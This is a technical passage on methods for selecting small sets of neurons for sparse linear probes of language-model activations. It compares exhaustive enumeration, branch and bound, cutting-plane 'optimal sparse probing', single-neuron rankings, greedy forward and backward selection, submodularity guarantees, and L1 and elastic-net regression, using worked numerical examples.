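Discarding the neurons that predict the concept poorly by themselves would shrink the search, but the earlier example with passage lengths showed that this can remove a useful one. A standard formula shows how much accuracy it can cost. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that the activations in each follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with the same covariance matrix Σ but different means. If δ is the vector of differences between the means, the best possible accuracy is

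$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2}\right), \qquad D^2 = \delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \delta,$$

where Φ(*z*) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. *D* measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise.

Suppose a neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 1 within each class and a mean 1.5 higher for French than for English. Then *D* is 1.5 and the accuracy is Φ(0.75), or 77%. A second neuron has the same standard deviation, but its mean is the same for both languages, so by itself it gets 50%, no better than chance. If its noise has a correlation of 0.9 with the first neuron's noise, perhaps because both respond to passage length, the best probe subtracts 0.9 times the second activation from the first. The difference between the French and English means is still 1.5, but the variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the standard deviation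 falls to 0.44. *D* rises to 1.5/0.44 = 3.4, and the accuracy rises to 96%.

The improvement depends heavily on the correlation:

| Noise correlation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the pair | 77% | 78% | 81% | 85% | 96% |

If neurons in a layer are only weakly correlated within each class, discarding those whose mean activation doesn't differ between classes does little harm. Discarding them is riskiest when many neurons share a strong source of variation unrelated to the concept.

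Selecting the neurons with the highest individual scores can also select redundant neurons. Suppose we instead pair the first neuron with one with a mean difference of 1.5 and a noise correlation of 0.9. The two are nearly copies, and together they reach only 78% accuracy. A ranking by individual accuracy would choose this pair over the one that reaches 96%.

The best pair can even consist of the two worst neurons. Suppose that two neurons have mean differences of 1.5 and independent noise, which gives each an accuracy of 77% alone and the pair an accuracy of 86%. Two other neurons have mean differences of 0.5 and 0, and accuracies of 60% and 50% alone. If their noise has a correlation of 0.99 with each other and is independent of the noise in the first two, their accuracy together is 96%. A search that starts with the best single neuron and never removes it cannot find this pair.

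Cover and Van Campenhout (1977), in *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*, proved that for any best-to-worst ordering of the subsets of neurons in which no set ranks below one of its own subsets, there is a pair of Gaussian distributions whose error rates follow exactly that order. Therefore, no procedure that picks neurons one after another, without trying all the sets, is guaranteed to find the best set of size *k*.

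Peña and Nilsson, in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, prove the same for discrete features, such as neurons that are either on or off. But they also show that the smallest set that predicts as well as all the features together is unique if every combination of feature values can occur and no combination leaves the two most likely labels tied. In that case, one can find the set by discarding unneeded features one at a time, in any order.

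The earlier French example, in which discarding neurons in different orders gave different sets, violates the first condition. Neuron F is never on while N, R and L are all off, because every French passage from France is a news story, a recipe or a letter. Neurons in a real layer often carry overlapping information, so it is at best unclear whether the condition holds there. The result also assumes unlimited data and a classifier that can compute any function of the features. Finally, it covers only sets that lose no accuracy, which may contain thousands of neurons in a large layer, so it does not apply when a researcher wants the smallest set that keeps 95% of the full-layer score.

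### Enumeration in small pools

When the set has only one neuron, testing every candidate takes little computation. Knauer and Rodner did this as a baseline in their search for grandmother cells in TabPFN, whose 12 layers have 2,304 units in total. For every diagnosis code, they trained a separate probe on each unit and kept the unit whose probe had the highest likelihood. This exhaustive search gives the same answer as a specialised solver and takes less computation. The 24 broadest codes would require about 55,000 probes, which would take under a minute at a millisecond each.

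However, the unit that predicts a code best may not be the one that responds to it most selectively. Knauer and Rodner also searched all pairs of units and codes using two measures of their own. The first is how strongly a unit is associated with a code compared with other units, and the second is how much of the unit's association is with that code rather than other codes. The units found by the exhaustive probes did worse on these measures. This is partly because the other search optimised the measures directly, but it still shows that the best unit depends on the score used, even when the search is exact.

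For larger sets, enumeration is practical only after filtering the pool. These are the times for one concept in one layer, again at a millisecond per probe:

| Pool | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 neurons | 1 second | 20 seconds | 35 minutes | 6 days |
| 1,024 neurons | 9 minutes | 50 hours | 290 years | 920 million years |

A pool of 50 neurons contains 2.1 million sets of five. Scoring them all is manageable for a single concept, but repeating the search for 100 concepts in 32 layers would take two and a half months on one processor. Enumeration is simple to program and hard to get wrong. It also scores every set, so the researcher can see how many come close to the best.

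### Branch and bound

An exact search can rule out a set without training a probe on it. Adding a neuron to a probe never increases its training loss, so the training loss of a probe on a large set is a lower bound on that of a probe on any smaller set inside it.

Suppose the pool has 50 neurons and the best set of five found so far has a loss of 0.30. We remove neurons 7 and 12 and train a probe on all the other 48. If its loss is 0.32, every set of five without those two neurons has a loss of at least 0.32. Training one probe has therefore ruled out 1.7 million sets, or 81% of the total, so the best set must contain neuron 7, neuron 12 or both.

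Branch and bound applies this reasoning repeatedly. It divides the sets into those that include a particular neuron and those that don't, then divides each group by another neuron, and so on, which produces a tree. For each branch, the algorithm computes a lower bound on the loss. If the bound is no lower than the loss of the best set found so far, it discards the whole branch. Otherwise it divides the branch further. When no branches remain, the best set found is optimal. In the worst case the algorithm discards nothing and lists every set, which is consistent with the NP-hardness results.

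How well this works depends on how tight the bound is. A probe on 48 neurons usually has a much lower loss than the best probe on five, so the simple bound above usually rules out nothing. Practical methods use tighter bounds that keep some version of the limit on the number of neurons. A common approach is to let the algorithm select fractions of neurons, such as half of one and a quarter of another, as long as the fractions add up to at most *k*. This relaxed problem is much easier to solve, and its optimum is still a lower bound because whole selections are a special case of fractional ones.

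Recent solvers can handle about as many candidates as there are neurons in a layer. *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs* (2025) uses branch and bound for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. At each branch, it looks for a good set with beam search, a heuristic that builds sets step by step and keeps only the best few each time. It then branches on the member of that set whose removal would increase the loss most. The test problems included synthetic data with 16,000 features and a limit of 10 features per set, and a real dataset with 91,598 features. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) processes many branches at once on a graphics processor. It reports proofs of optimality for all its test problems and speedups of ten to a hundred times. It can also collect every set whose loss is close to the optimum.

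These results suggest that an exact search of a whole layer may now be feasible for small budgets, though it was not for Gurnee and colleagues in 2023. But neural activations may well be harder to search than the data used in these tests. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (2026), for example, generated synthetic features with a correlation parameter of only 0.5 and limited the size of each coefficient, which makes the bounds tighter. Its real datasets came from outside interpretability, including one of bank customers' transactions.

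La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, used bounds for the reverse problem in image networks, which is to find the combination of concepts that best matches where a given neuron is active. An exhaustive search would have required about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations in a typical setting, but quickly computed estimates of the best achievable match let them skip most combinations. They found that beam search, the usual method, had missed the best combination for 10 to 40% of explanations when the concepts overlapped.

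In one example, beam search explained a neuron as "table in a dining room, or lamp", which scored 0.045 on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The optimal explanation was "table or chair, in a dining room", which scored 0.051. An exact search can change the interpretation of a neuron considerably while improving the score only slightly. The same could easily happen when searching for neurons.

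### Cutting planes and optimal sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues used a different exact method, which they call optimal sparse probing. The algorithm, from *Sparse Classification* (Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, 2017), trains probes on a few sets and uses each probe to derive bounds for all the other sets.

For a set *S*, let *L*(*S*) be the lowest training loss that a probe on those neurons can reach, including a penalty on large coefficients:

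$$L(S) = \min_{c,\,\beta}\; \sum_{i} \ell\Big(y_i,\; c + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j\, a_j(x_i)\Big) + \frac{1}{2\gamma} \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j^2$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if example *i* has the concept and −1 if it doesn't, ℓ is the loss for one example, and a smaller γ means a stronger penalty. The algorithm represents each set as a list of numbers $s_j$, where $s_j$ is 1 if neuron *j* is in the set and 0 if it isn't.

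Bertsimas and colleagues show that the same loss can be written as a maximum instead of a minimum:

$$L(s) = \max_{\alpha}\; \Big[ -\sum_i \hat{\ell}(y_i, \alpha_i) \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_j s_j \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\, a_j(x_i)\Big)^2 \Big]$$

Each example has one number $\alpha_i$, and these numbers must sum to zero. The function $\hat{\ell}$ depends on the type of loss but not on the choice of neurons. This form is useful because, for any fixed α, the expression in brackets is linear in *s*. Since *L* is the maximum over all α, each of these linear functions is a lower bound on *L* for every set.

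Training a probe on one set $s^{(t)}$ gives the α that attains the maximum there, so the corresponding bound is exact for that set. Written out, it is

$$L(s) \;\ge\; L(s^{(t)}) - \sum_j g_j \,(s_j - s_j^{(t)}), \qquad g_j = \frac{\gamma}{2} \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\, a_j(x_i)\Big)^2.$$

This inequality is called a cut. The numbers $\alpha_i$ are largest in magnitude for the examples the current probe gets most wrong, so $g_j$ is large if neuron *j*'s activations line up with the probe's errors. Adding neuron *j* to the set would reduce the loss by at most $g_j$. If the neuron is already in the set, removing it would increase the loss by at least $g_j$.

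The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a starting set with a heuristic, train a probe on it and compute the cut. The probe's loss is an upper bound on the optimum, since the best set can't be worse than one already found.
2. Find the set of at most *k* neurons for which the cuts so far allow the lowest loss. This lowest value is a lower bound on the optimum.
3. Train a probe on that set. If its loss is the lowest so far, it becomes the new upper bound.
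4. If the lower bound has reached the upper bound, stop. Otherwise, add the new probe's cut and go back to step 2.

An invented example has four neurons and a budget of two, so there are six possible pairs. The algorithm starts with neurons 1 and 2, which have a loss of 40, and finds *g* values of 10, 6, 12 and 3 for the four neurons. Swapping neuron 2 for neuron 3 could at best give a loss of 40 + 6 − 12 = 34. This is the lowest value for any pair, so it is the lower bound. The algorithm therefore trains the next probe on neurons 1 and 3, and the actual loss is 36. The new *g* values are 9, 5, 8 and 4.

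| Pair | Lowest possible loss after one probe | After two probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 40 (trained) | 40 |
| 1, 3 | 34 | 36 (trained) |
| 2, 3 | 38 | 40 |
| 3, 4 | 41 | 41 |
| 1, 4 | 43 | 43 |
| 2, 4 | 47 | 47 |

Each entry is the higher of the bounds available for that pair. After the second probe, no pair can have a loss below 36, and neurons 1 and 3 have a loss of exactly 36. This proves that they are the best pair after training two probes instead of six.

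With more neurons, step 2 is a difficult search, though it only involves linear functions and needs no new probes. Bertsimas and colleagues solve it with a commercial branch-and-bound solver. They add the cuts to a single search tree as they go, rather than starting a new search after every probe.

On a synthetic problem with 1,000 features, of which 30 mattered, Bertsimas and colleagues found that the algorithm reached the best set quickly and spent most of its time raising the lower bound. A run that hits its time limit may therefore have already found the best set without proving it. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is the most that any other set could improve the loss. If we had stopped the example above when the upper bound was 36 and the lower bound was 34, we would know that no pair could improve the loss by more than 2.

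More data can make the search faster. In the same kind of synthetic problem, the algorithm needed thousands of cuts with few examples and reached its three-minute limit. With many examples, it needed fewer than 20 cuts and finished in seconds, probably because the best set stands out more clearly when there is less sampling noise. But these data had a true set of 30 features by design. If a layer contains many almost equally good sets, more examples may not separate them enough to help.

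The search is also slower when the penalty is weak. In the synthetic tests, it sometimes took minutes at values of γ that were worth trying. Gurnee and colleagues note that the penalty often has to be fairly strong for the algorithm to finish in reasonable time.

### What the guarantee covers

A completed run proves that no other set of at most *k* neurons in the pool has a lower penalised training loss at the chosen value of γ. The selected set may still not be the best one for the concept.

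The proof applies to training loss, while the researcher usually wants a high F1 on new data. Sets with lower training loss tend to have a higher F1 on new data, but luck can inflate the training scores of neurons selected by exact search too. The solver Gurnee and colleagues used also selected neurons for a support vector machine, whose loss is zero for examples far enough on the correct side of the boundary. They then scored the selected neurons with a retrained logistic probe, for which the same set may not be optimal.

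Changing the penalty can also change the optimal set. A strong penalty favours neurons that separate the classes with small coefficients. It works against pairs like the one that reached 96% earlier, where the probe subtracts one activation from another and needs larger coefficients to separate the classes clearly. If a researcher strengthens the penalty only to make the solver finish, the solver finds the exact optimum for a slightly different objective. The researcher can run the search at several values of γ to check whether it selects the same neurons.

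The restriction to a pool is probably the most important of these limits. Gurnee and colleagues ran their exact search on a pool of 50 neurons, which in a layer of Pythia 6.9B contains about two in every ten trillion of the possible sets of five. They filtered by difference in means, so the pool would almost certainly exclude a neuron like the one that raised the accuracy from 77% to 96% in the Gaussian example.

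Finally, the guarantee holds only if the algorithm finishes. Gurnee and colleagues limited each run to 60 seconds and report that runs often reached the limit, especially for larger sets. The average run time in their comparison was 53 seconds. Many of their "optimal" sets are therefore the best the solver found in a minute and are not proven optimal. Simple rankings scored almost as well on held-out data. At a millisecond per probe, enumeration could have checked every set of up to three neurons in the same pool in about 20 seconds.

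Gurnee and colleagues suggest using fast heuristics to find promising layers and neurons, then exact methods to improve and verify the selection. That seems reasonable as long as "verify" refers only to sets in the filtered pool. A researcher who reports an optimal set should state the pool, the loss, the penalty and the final upper and lower bounds, so readers can tell whether the search finished and which sets it ruled out.

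## Heuristics for choosing the neurons

Since exact search is feasible only for small sets or small pools, researchers usually choose neurons with a heuristic, a fast rule with no guarantee of finding the best set. The fastest heuristics are rankings, which score each neuron separately and take the top *k*. Other heuristics score neurons together, which takes more computation but avoids some of the errors of ranking. In both cases, researchers then train a new probe on the chosen neurons.

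### Scoring neurons one at a time

The simplest score is the difference between a neuron's mean activation on positive and on negative examples:

$$s_j = \left|\mu_j^{+} - \mu_j^{-}\right|$$

Computing it takes one pass over the data. Gurnee and colleagues needed 0.29 seconds to select neurons this way and train the final probe, compared with 0.26 seconds for randomly picked neurons, so the selection took almost no time. Some versions, including the one that *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) calls Probeless, leave out the absolute value, so they miss neurons whose activation drops when the concept is present.

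The mean difference favours neurons with large activations, even if they are noisy. Suppose neuron G averages 12 on French passages and 10 on English ones, with a standard deviation of 8 within each language. Neuron H averages 1.0 on French and 0.4 on English, with a standard deviation of 0.2. G has the larger difference, 2 against 0.6, but by the Gaussian formula from the previous section, a probe on G would be 55% accurate and a probe on H would be 93% accurate.

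*Beyond SAEs* (2026), which selects units from a learned dictionary instead of neurons, first divides each unit's activations by their mean nonzero size. That would give G a score of 0.18 and H 0.86. The division corrects for scale but not for noise, so a neuron with the same averages as H but five times the noise would get the same score.

The F-statistic corrects for both. With two classes of $n_+$ and $n_-$ examples, it is

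$$F_j = \frac{n_+\, n_-}{n_+ + n_-} \cdot \frac{(\mu_j^{+} - \mu_j^{-})^2}{s_j^2}$$

where $s_j^2$ is the neuron's variance within the classes. The first factor is the same for every neuron, so the ranking depends only on the mean difference measured in standard deviations, which is 3 for H and 0.25 for G. Gurnee and colleagues timed this method at 0.30 seconds, so there is little reason to prefer the raw mean difference.

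Both scores miss neurons that respond to the concept without changing their average. Mutual information can detect these:

$$I_j = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A_j)$$

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and the other term is the uncertainty that remains once we know the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on every English passage and either 0 or 2, equally often, on French ones. The activation determines the language, so with equally many passages in each language the mutual information is one bit, the maximum, but the mean difference and the F-statistic are both zero. A logistic probe can't use this neuron alone, because the probe's best coefficient is zero whenever the two class means are equal. Much of mutual information's extra sensitivity is therefore wasted if the final classifier is linear. Mutual information is also slow to estimate for continuous activations.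 It took Gurnee and colleagues 32 seconds, about a hundred times as long as the F-statistic.

Average precision measures how well a neuron ranks the examples. The researcher sorts them from highest to lowest activation and computes

$$\text{AP}_j = \frac{1}{n_+} \sum_{i:\, y_i = 1} \frac{\text{number of positives ranked at or above } i}{\text{rank of } i}$$

If three of ten passages are French and sorting by a neuron's activation puts them first, second and fifth, the neuron's average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/5)/3 = 0.87. A random order scores roughly the share of positives in the data. Because the score depends only on the order, a few extreme activations cannot dominate it as they can a mean. But a neuron whose activation falls when the concept is present scores badly unless the researcher also sorts from lowest to highest.

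*Psychological Concept Neurons* uses average precision to pick the top 1,000 neurons for each of five personality traits in Llama 3 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. It ranks them using the 60 statements of a personality questionnaire, 12 for each trait. With so few statements, neurons can score well by chance. Even if no neuron carried information about a trait, the 1,000 highest-ranked would have AUROCs above about 0.77.

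*GPT and Prejudice* (2025) keeps only units that fire more often when the concept is present than when it is absent, then ranks them by average precision. It also checks whether concepts share a unit, and calls the unit dominant for one concept only if its average precision for the next-best concept is at most 80% as high.

A ranking by single-neuron F1 uses the same measure as the final evaluation. The researcher has to turn each neuron's activations into predictions, either by choosing a cutoff or by training a one-neuron probe, which takes *d* fits for *d* neurons. For a budget of one, this amounts to the exhaustive search described earlier. Fan and colleagues use a related score called intersection over union, the number of tokens where the neuron fires and the concept is present divided by the number where at least one of these is true. In terms of the counts used earlier,

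$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}},$$

so at any given cutoffs the two scores produce the same ranking.

The rule for combining the top-ranked neurons also matters. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* ranks neurons by F1 and predicts that the concept is present only if all the selected neurons are active. This works for shared neurons that overlap only on the concept, like the three that respond to "social security". It fails if the concept is a union of cases that different neurons detect. In the earlier French example, neuron F detects passages from France, neuron Q detects passages from Quebec, and the two are never active together. The rule would therefore find no French passages, while a linear probe on the same two neurons finds all of them.

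A different approach scores neurons by their effect on the network's output. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons involved in predicting nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in Llama 3 8B. For each incomplete sentence, they estimated every neuron's contribution to the prediction by raising its value from zero to its actual level in ten steps and averaging the gradient of the output along the way. They kept the top 5% in each layer. For each part of speech, they then took the 100 neurons per layer that appeared most often in these lists. (They read one of the two terms of the gated product, not the full activation.)

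These neurons might simply contribute to every prediction, so the researchers applied a chi-squared test to each one and kept those with a p-value below 0.05. The test compares how often a neuron appeared for each part of speech, $O_i$, with how often it would appear if the part of speech made no difference, $E_i$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

With four categories, χ² values above 7.8 are significant at the 5% level. Suppose the categories are equally common. A neuron that appears 40 times for nouns and 20 times for each other category has a χ² of 12. But a neuron that appears 1,120 times for nouns and 960 times for each other category has a χ² of 19, even though only 28% of its appearances are for nouns. With enough data, the test therefore keeps neurons that are barely selective, so it is better to rank neurons by the difference in proportions than by the p-value.

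### Redundant neurons

All these methods can select near-copies, like the redundant pair in the previous section, because a neuron's score doesn't depend on which others are in the set. An example with three neurons shows why this is a problem. Each has a standard deviation of 1 within each language. Neuron A's mean is 1.5 higher for French than for English, B's is 1.4 higher, and C's is 1.0 higher. The noise in A and B has a correlation of 0.95, and C's noise is independent of both.

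| Neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A | 77.3% |
| B | 75.8% |
| C | 69.1% |
| A and B | 77.4% |
| B and C | 80.5% |
| A and C | 81.6% |
| A, B and C | 81.7% |

Every score in the previous subsection ranks A first, B second and C third. Choosing the top two neurons therefore gives A and B, which reach 77.4%. That is almost no improvement over A alone, because B is nearly a copy of A. B is higher for French, but the best probe on A and B gives it a small negative coefficient, because B is mainly useful for cancelling a little of A's noise. The best pair is A and C, which reach 81.6%, although C is the weakest of the three.

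Redundancy also makes a concept seem to need more neurons than it does. If a layer had ten near-copies of A, a ranking would place all of them ahead of C. A researcher who added neurons in that order until accuracy reached 80% would report more than ten neurons when two are enough.

### Adding neurons one by one

Greedy forward selection avoids this mistake by choosing each neuron for what it adds to those already chosen. It trains a probe on every neuron separately and keeps the best neuron. Then it trains a probe on every pair that includes that neuron, keeps the best pair, and continues adding one neuron at a time until the set has *k* members. In the example, it starts with A and then chooses C, which adds 4.3 percentage points, over B, which adds almost nothing.

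The number of probes is

$$d + (d-1) + \cdots + (d-k+1) = kd - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}.$$

Choosing five neurons this way from a layer of 16,384 takes 81,910 probes, or about 82 seconds at the millisecond per probe assumed earlier. Testing every set of five would take 310 million years.

Orthogonal matching pursuit needs only *k* fits. At each step it looks at the current probe's errors, which are the differences between the labels $y_i$ (here 1 or 0) and the predicted probabilities $p_i$, and computes how well each unused neuron lines up with them:

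$$r_j = \sum_i (y_i - p_i)\, a_j(x_i)$$

With all neurons on the same scale, matching pursuit adds the neuron with the largest absolute value of $r_j$ and retrains the probe. The cutting-plane method in the previous section uses a similar quantity to bound how much a neuron could help. In the example with A, B and C, B explains little more once A is in the probe, so matching pursuit also picks C.

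The shortcut can miss useful neurons that are strongly correlated with those already chosen. The chosen neurons predict most of such a neuron's activation, so $r_j$ may be small, but the rest may still explain the errors well if the probe gives it a large coefficient. Forward selection detects this because it trains the probe and measures the improvement.

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, found a way to do forward selection without training a probe for each candidate. Choosing 50 of the 768 coordinates in a layer of BERT, an older language model, would have taken about 38,000 fits for each grammatical property. They instead modelled the activations in each class as a Gaussian distribution. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all the neurons in a class, one gets the distribution of any subset *S* by deleting the entries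 for the other neurons. The probability of the concept is then

$$p(\text{present} \mid a_S) = \frac{\pi_+\, \mathcal{N}(a_S;\, \mu^+_S, \Sigma^+_S)}{\pi_+\, \mathcal{N}(a_S;\, \mu^+_S, \Sigma^+_S) + \pi_-\, \mathcal{N}(a_S;\, \mu^-_S, \Sigma^-_S)}$$

where $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of positive and negative examples. One fit provides a probe for every possible subset, and the greedy search only has to evaluate this formula on held-out data. Across 36 languages, they found that an average of 35 coordinates carried a reasonable amount of the information about a property.

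The method is less suitable for MLP neurons. BERT's hidden coordinates have at least roughly bell-shaped distributions, but Gurnee and colleagues mention an enormous spike around zero in the activations they studied, because the nonlinearity squashes negative inputs. The covariance matrix is also harder to estimate. For each class, it has about 295,000 distinct entries for 768 coordinates and 134 million for a layer of 16,384 neurons. With fewer examples than neurons, a reliable estimate requires further assumptions, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues already needed a Bayesian prior to keep the matrix usable.

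*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) removes the Gaussian assumption. It trains a single probe while repeatedly hiding random subsets of the neurons, so the probe learns to predict from the neurons that remain. The training also adjusts how often each neuron is included. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022) uses this probe with a greedy search to find the best *k* neurons. All the subsets share one set of coefficients, which cannot be the best for every subset.

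### Removing neurons one by one

Backward elimination starts with the whole pool. It trains one probe for each neuron it could remove, drops the neuron whose removal does the least harm, and repeats until *k* are left. This can find combinations that forward selection misses. In the previous section's example with two good neurons and two weak ones that cancel each other's noise, forward selection ends with the good pair, at 86%. Backward elimination starts with all four. Removing either weak neuron would do more harm than removing a good one, so it drops the two good ones and ends with the weak pair, at 96%.

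But it is expensive, with

$$d + (d-1) + \cdots + (k+1) = \frac{d(d+1) - k(k+1)}{2}$$

fits. For a layer of 16,384 neurons this is 134 million, most of them on thousands of neurons each. If there are more neurons than examples, the first probes can usually fit the training data perfectly whichever neuron one removes, so the early decisions are close to arbitrary. Backward elimination is therefore practical only after filtering or near the end of another search. When neurons are redundant, it can also end with a set that is irreducible but not minimum, as in the French example.

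### When greedy selection has a guarantee

Forward selection works well if neurons have diminishing returns, meaning that a neuron never adds more to the score of a large set than to that of a smaller set inside it. A score with this property is called submodular. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016) cites a classical result by Nemhauser and colleagues that if adding a neuron never lowers a submodular score, forward selection reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible score for the same number of neurons.

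Probe scores are not submodular in general, because two neurons can be worth more together than separately. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, measure how far a score departs from diminishing returns. Their score *f*(*S*) is R², the share of the label's variance that a linear fit on the neurons in *S* explains. They define the submodularity ratio as

$$\eta = \min_{L,\,T}\; \frac{\sum_{j \in T} \big[f(L \cup \{j\}) - f(L)\big]}{f(L \cup T) - f(L)}$$

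where *L* is any subset of the neurons that the greedy search chose, including the empty set, and *T* is any group of up to *k* other neurons. The numerator adds up what the members of *T* contribute separately, and the denominator is what they contribute together. The guarantee is then

$$f(S_{\text{greedy}}) \;\ge\; (1 - e^{-\eta})\, f(S_{\text{best}}).$$

Strong correlations can make η small. Das and Kempe prove that η is at least the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix of any 2*k* neurons. For two neurons with correlation *r*, that eigenvalue is 1 − |*r*|, so the guarantee is nearly useless when neurons are almost copies of each other.

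That is only a lower bound on η, though, and the true value can be much higher. The table below gives the fraction in the definition for three pairs, with *L* empty. When the classes are equally common and the activations are Gaussian, R² equals *D*²/(*D*² + 4), with *D* as in the accuracy formula. The last pair is the one from the previous section that reached 96%, with mean differences of 1.5 and 0 and a noise correlation of 0.9.

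| Pair | R² of each | R² together | Ratio | Eigenvalue bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, near-copies | 0.36, 0.33 | 0.36 | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| A and C, independent noise | 0.36, 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| Noise-cancelling pair | 0.36, 0 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

The near-copies have the worst eigenvalue bound but the highest submodularity ratio. They don't harm a greedy search, because once one of them is in the set, the other adds nothing. Pairs in which one neuron cancels the other's noise do harm it. So correlation weakens the guarantee in every case, but it harms the search only when the correlated neurons complement each other. Das and Kempe found the same in real datasets, where many variables were nearly redundant but the submodularity ratio was still much larger than the eigenvalue bound.

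Greedy selection can also do much better than its guarantee. In the example with two good neurons and two weak ones, η is about 0.05, which guarantees only about 5% of the best R². Forward selection finds a set with an R² of 0.53, which is 70% of the best pair's 0.76.

Elenberg and colleagues extend these results to logistic probes, scoring each set by its improvement in log-likelihood. Forward selection is still guaranteed 1 − *e*^(−η) of the best score. Matching pursuit has a weaker guarantee, which replaces η with a lower bound computed from how sharply the likelihood curves. A ranking is guaranteed only η/*k* of the best score. With η = 1 and five neurons, that is 20% for a ranking and 63% for forward selection. All these guarantees apply to fit to the training data for a given budget, not to F1 on new data or the size of the smallest set.

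### L1-penalised regression

Another way to choose neurons together is to train a single probe on all of them with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. L1-penalised regression, also known as the Lasso, minimises

$$\sum_i \ell_i(\beta) + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example *i* and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a coefficient away from zero costs λ per unit and reduces the loss by $|r_j|$ per unit, the same quantity that matching pursuit uses. A neuron therefore gets a nonzero coefficient only if $|r_j|$ would exceed λ without it. A squared penalty behaves differently because its cost near zero is negligible, so it shrinks the coefficients but hardly ever makes one exactly zero.

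The researcher keeps either all the neurons with nonzero coefficients or the *k* with the largest coefficients. The penalty also shrinks the nonzero coefficients, so researchers usually retrain a probe on the selected neurons with no penalty or a squared one. Gurnee and colleagues took about 8 seconds to select neurons this way from pools of 1,024.

A neuron's coefficient depends on the scale of its activations. If the activations were ten times larger, the neuron would need a coefficient only a tenth as large, and its L1 penalty would be a tenth as large too. Researchers therefore usually standardise the activations first. In one of their baselines, Knauer and Rodner instead ranked neurons by mean absolute SHAP value. For a linear probe, this is the size of the coefficient multiplied by the activation's average distance from its mean, which also removes the effect of scale.

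The method does not let the user set the number of neurons directly. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) used it to find which of 9,216 hidden-state coordinates (not MLP neurons) distinguish human writing from the output of six language models. For text by GPT-4, weakening the penalty by a factor of 50 raised the average number selected from 18 to 283. At a fixed penalty setting, the number also grew with the amount of data, from 0 with 500 texts to 29 with 2,000 and 80 with 7,500, because the total loss grows with the number of examples and the penalty does not.

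The number of nonzero coefficients is therefore a poor guide to how many neurons a concept needs. Blicharz and Grunwald report that 45 to 62 units were selected consistently, depending on the language model, but they had chosen the penalty to make the selection stable while keeping at least 50 units in each run. Estimating the size of the smallest set requires retraining probes on the top neuron, then the top two, the top three and so on, and applying a stopping rule.

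They also compared L1 with a ranking that kept every unit with an individual AUROC above 0.7 or below 0.3. For four of the six language models, L1 selected 58 to 74 units and the ranking selected 238 to 784. A ranking that collects redundant units would be expected to select more, although the number also depends on the cutoff of 0.7. The Jaccard similarity between the two selections was 0.05 to 0.19. This is low partly because the sets differ in size, since a set of 58 and a set of 784 can't have a similarity above about 0.07. But for GPT-2 the two sets had 85 and 86 units, and a similarity of at most 0.19 means that they shared no more than 27. For Cohere's model, the ranking selected fewer units than L1, 38 against 72.

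### Correlated neurons and the elastic net

L1 handles redundancy better than a ranking, but its choice among correlated neurons can be arbitrary. If two neurons have identical activations, the probe's predictions depend only on the sum of their coefficients, and any way of dividing that sum between them gives the same loss.

| Coefficients of the two copies | L1 penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
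| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The L1 penalty is the same in every row, so nothing in the data or the objective determines which copy to keep. The answer depends on details of the solver. Real neurons are rarely exact copies, but for near-copies small accidents of sampling decide. In the example with A, B and C, neuron A is truly the better one. With 20 passages in each language, B nonetheless has the larger measured mean difference in about 16% of samples, and L1 would then tend to select B. (The same accident would mislead a ranking or a greedy search. "Checking whether the set is stable and the only one" covers how to measure this.)

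The squared penalty is lowest when the copies share the coefficient equally. The elastic net adds both penalties:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_j |\beta_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

The elastic net combines an L1 penalty, which removes most neurons, with a squared penalty, which keeps correlated neurons together with similar coefficients. Fan and colleagues describe L1 as suited to finding a few specialised neurons, the squared penalty to finding groups that encode a concept jointly, and the elastic net as a compromise.

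Dropping one of two copies is right when the aim is to find a smallest set, provided that the researcher does not then describe the remaining one as "the" neuron for the concept. It is a mistake when the aim is to list all the neurons that carry the information, and the elastic net is more suitable there.

Taking the *k* neurons with the largest coefficients can drop the strongest signal if several neurons share it. For example, a probe might use four neurons, two of which are copies of each other with coefficients of 0.5 each, while the others have 0.7 and 0.6. The copies' shared signal is the strongest, with a combined coefficient of 1.0, but taking the top two neurons discards both copies.

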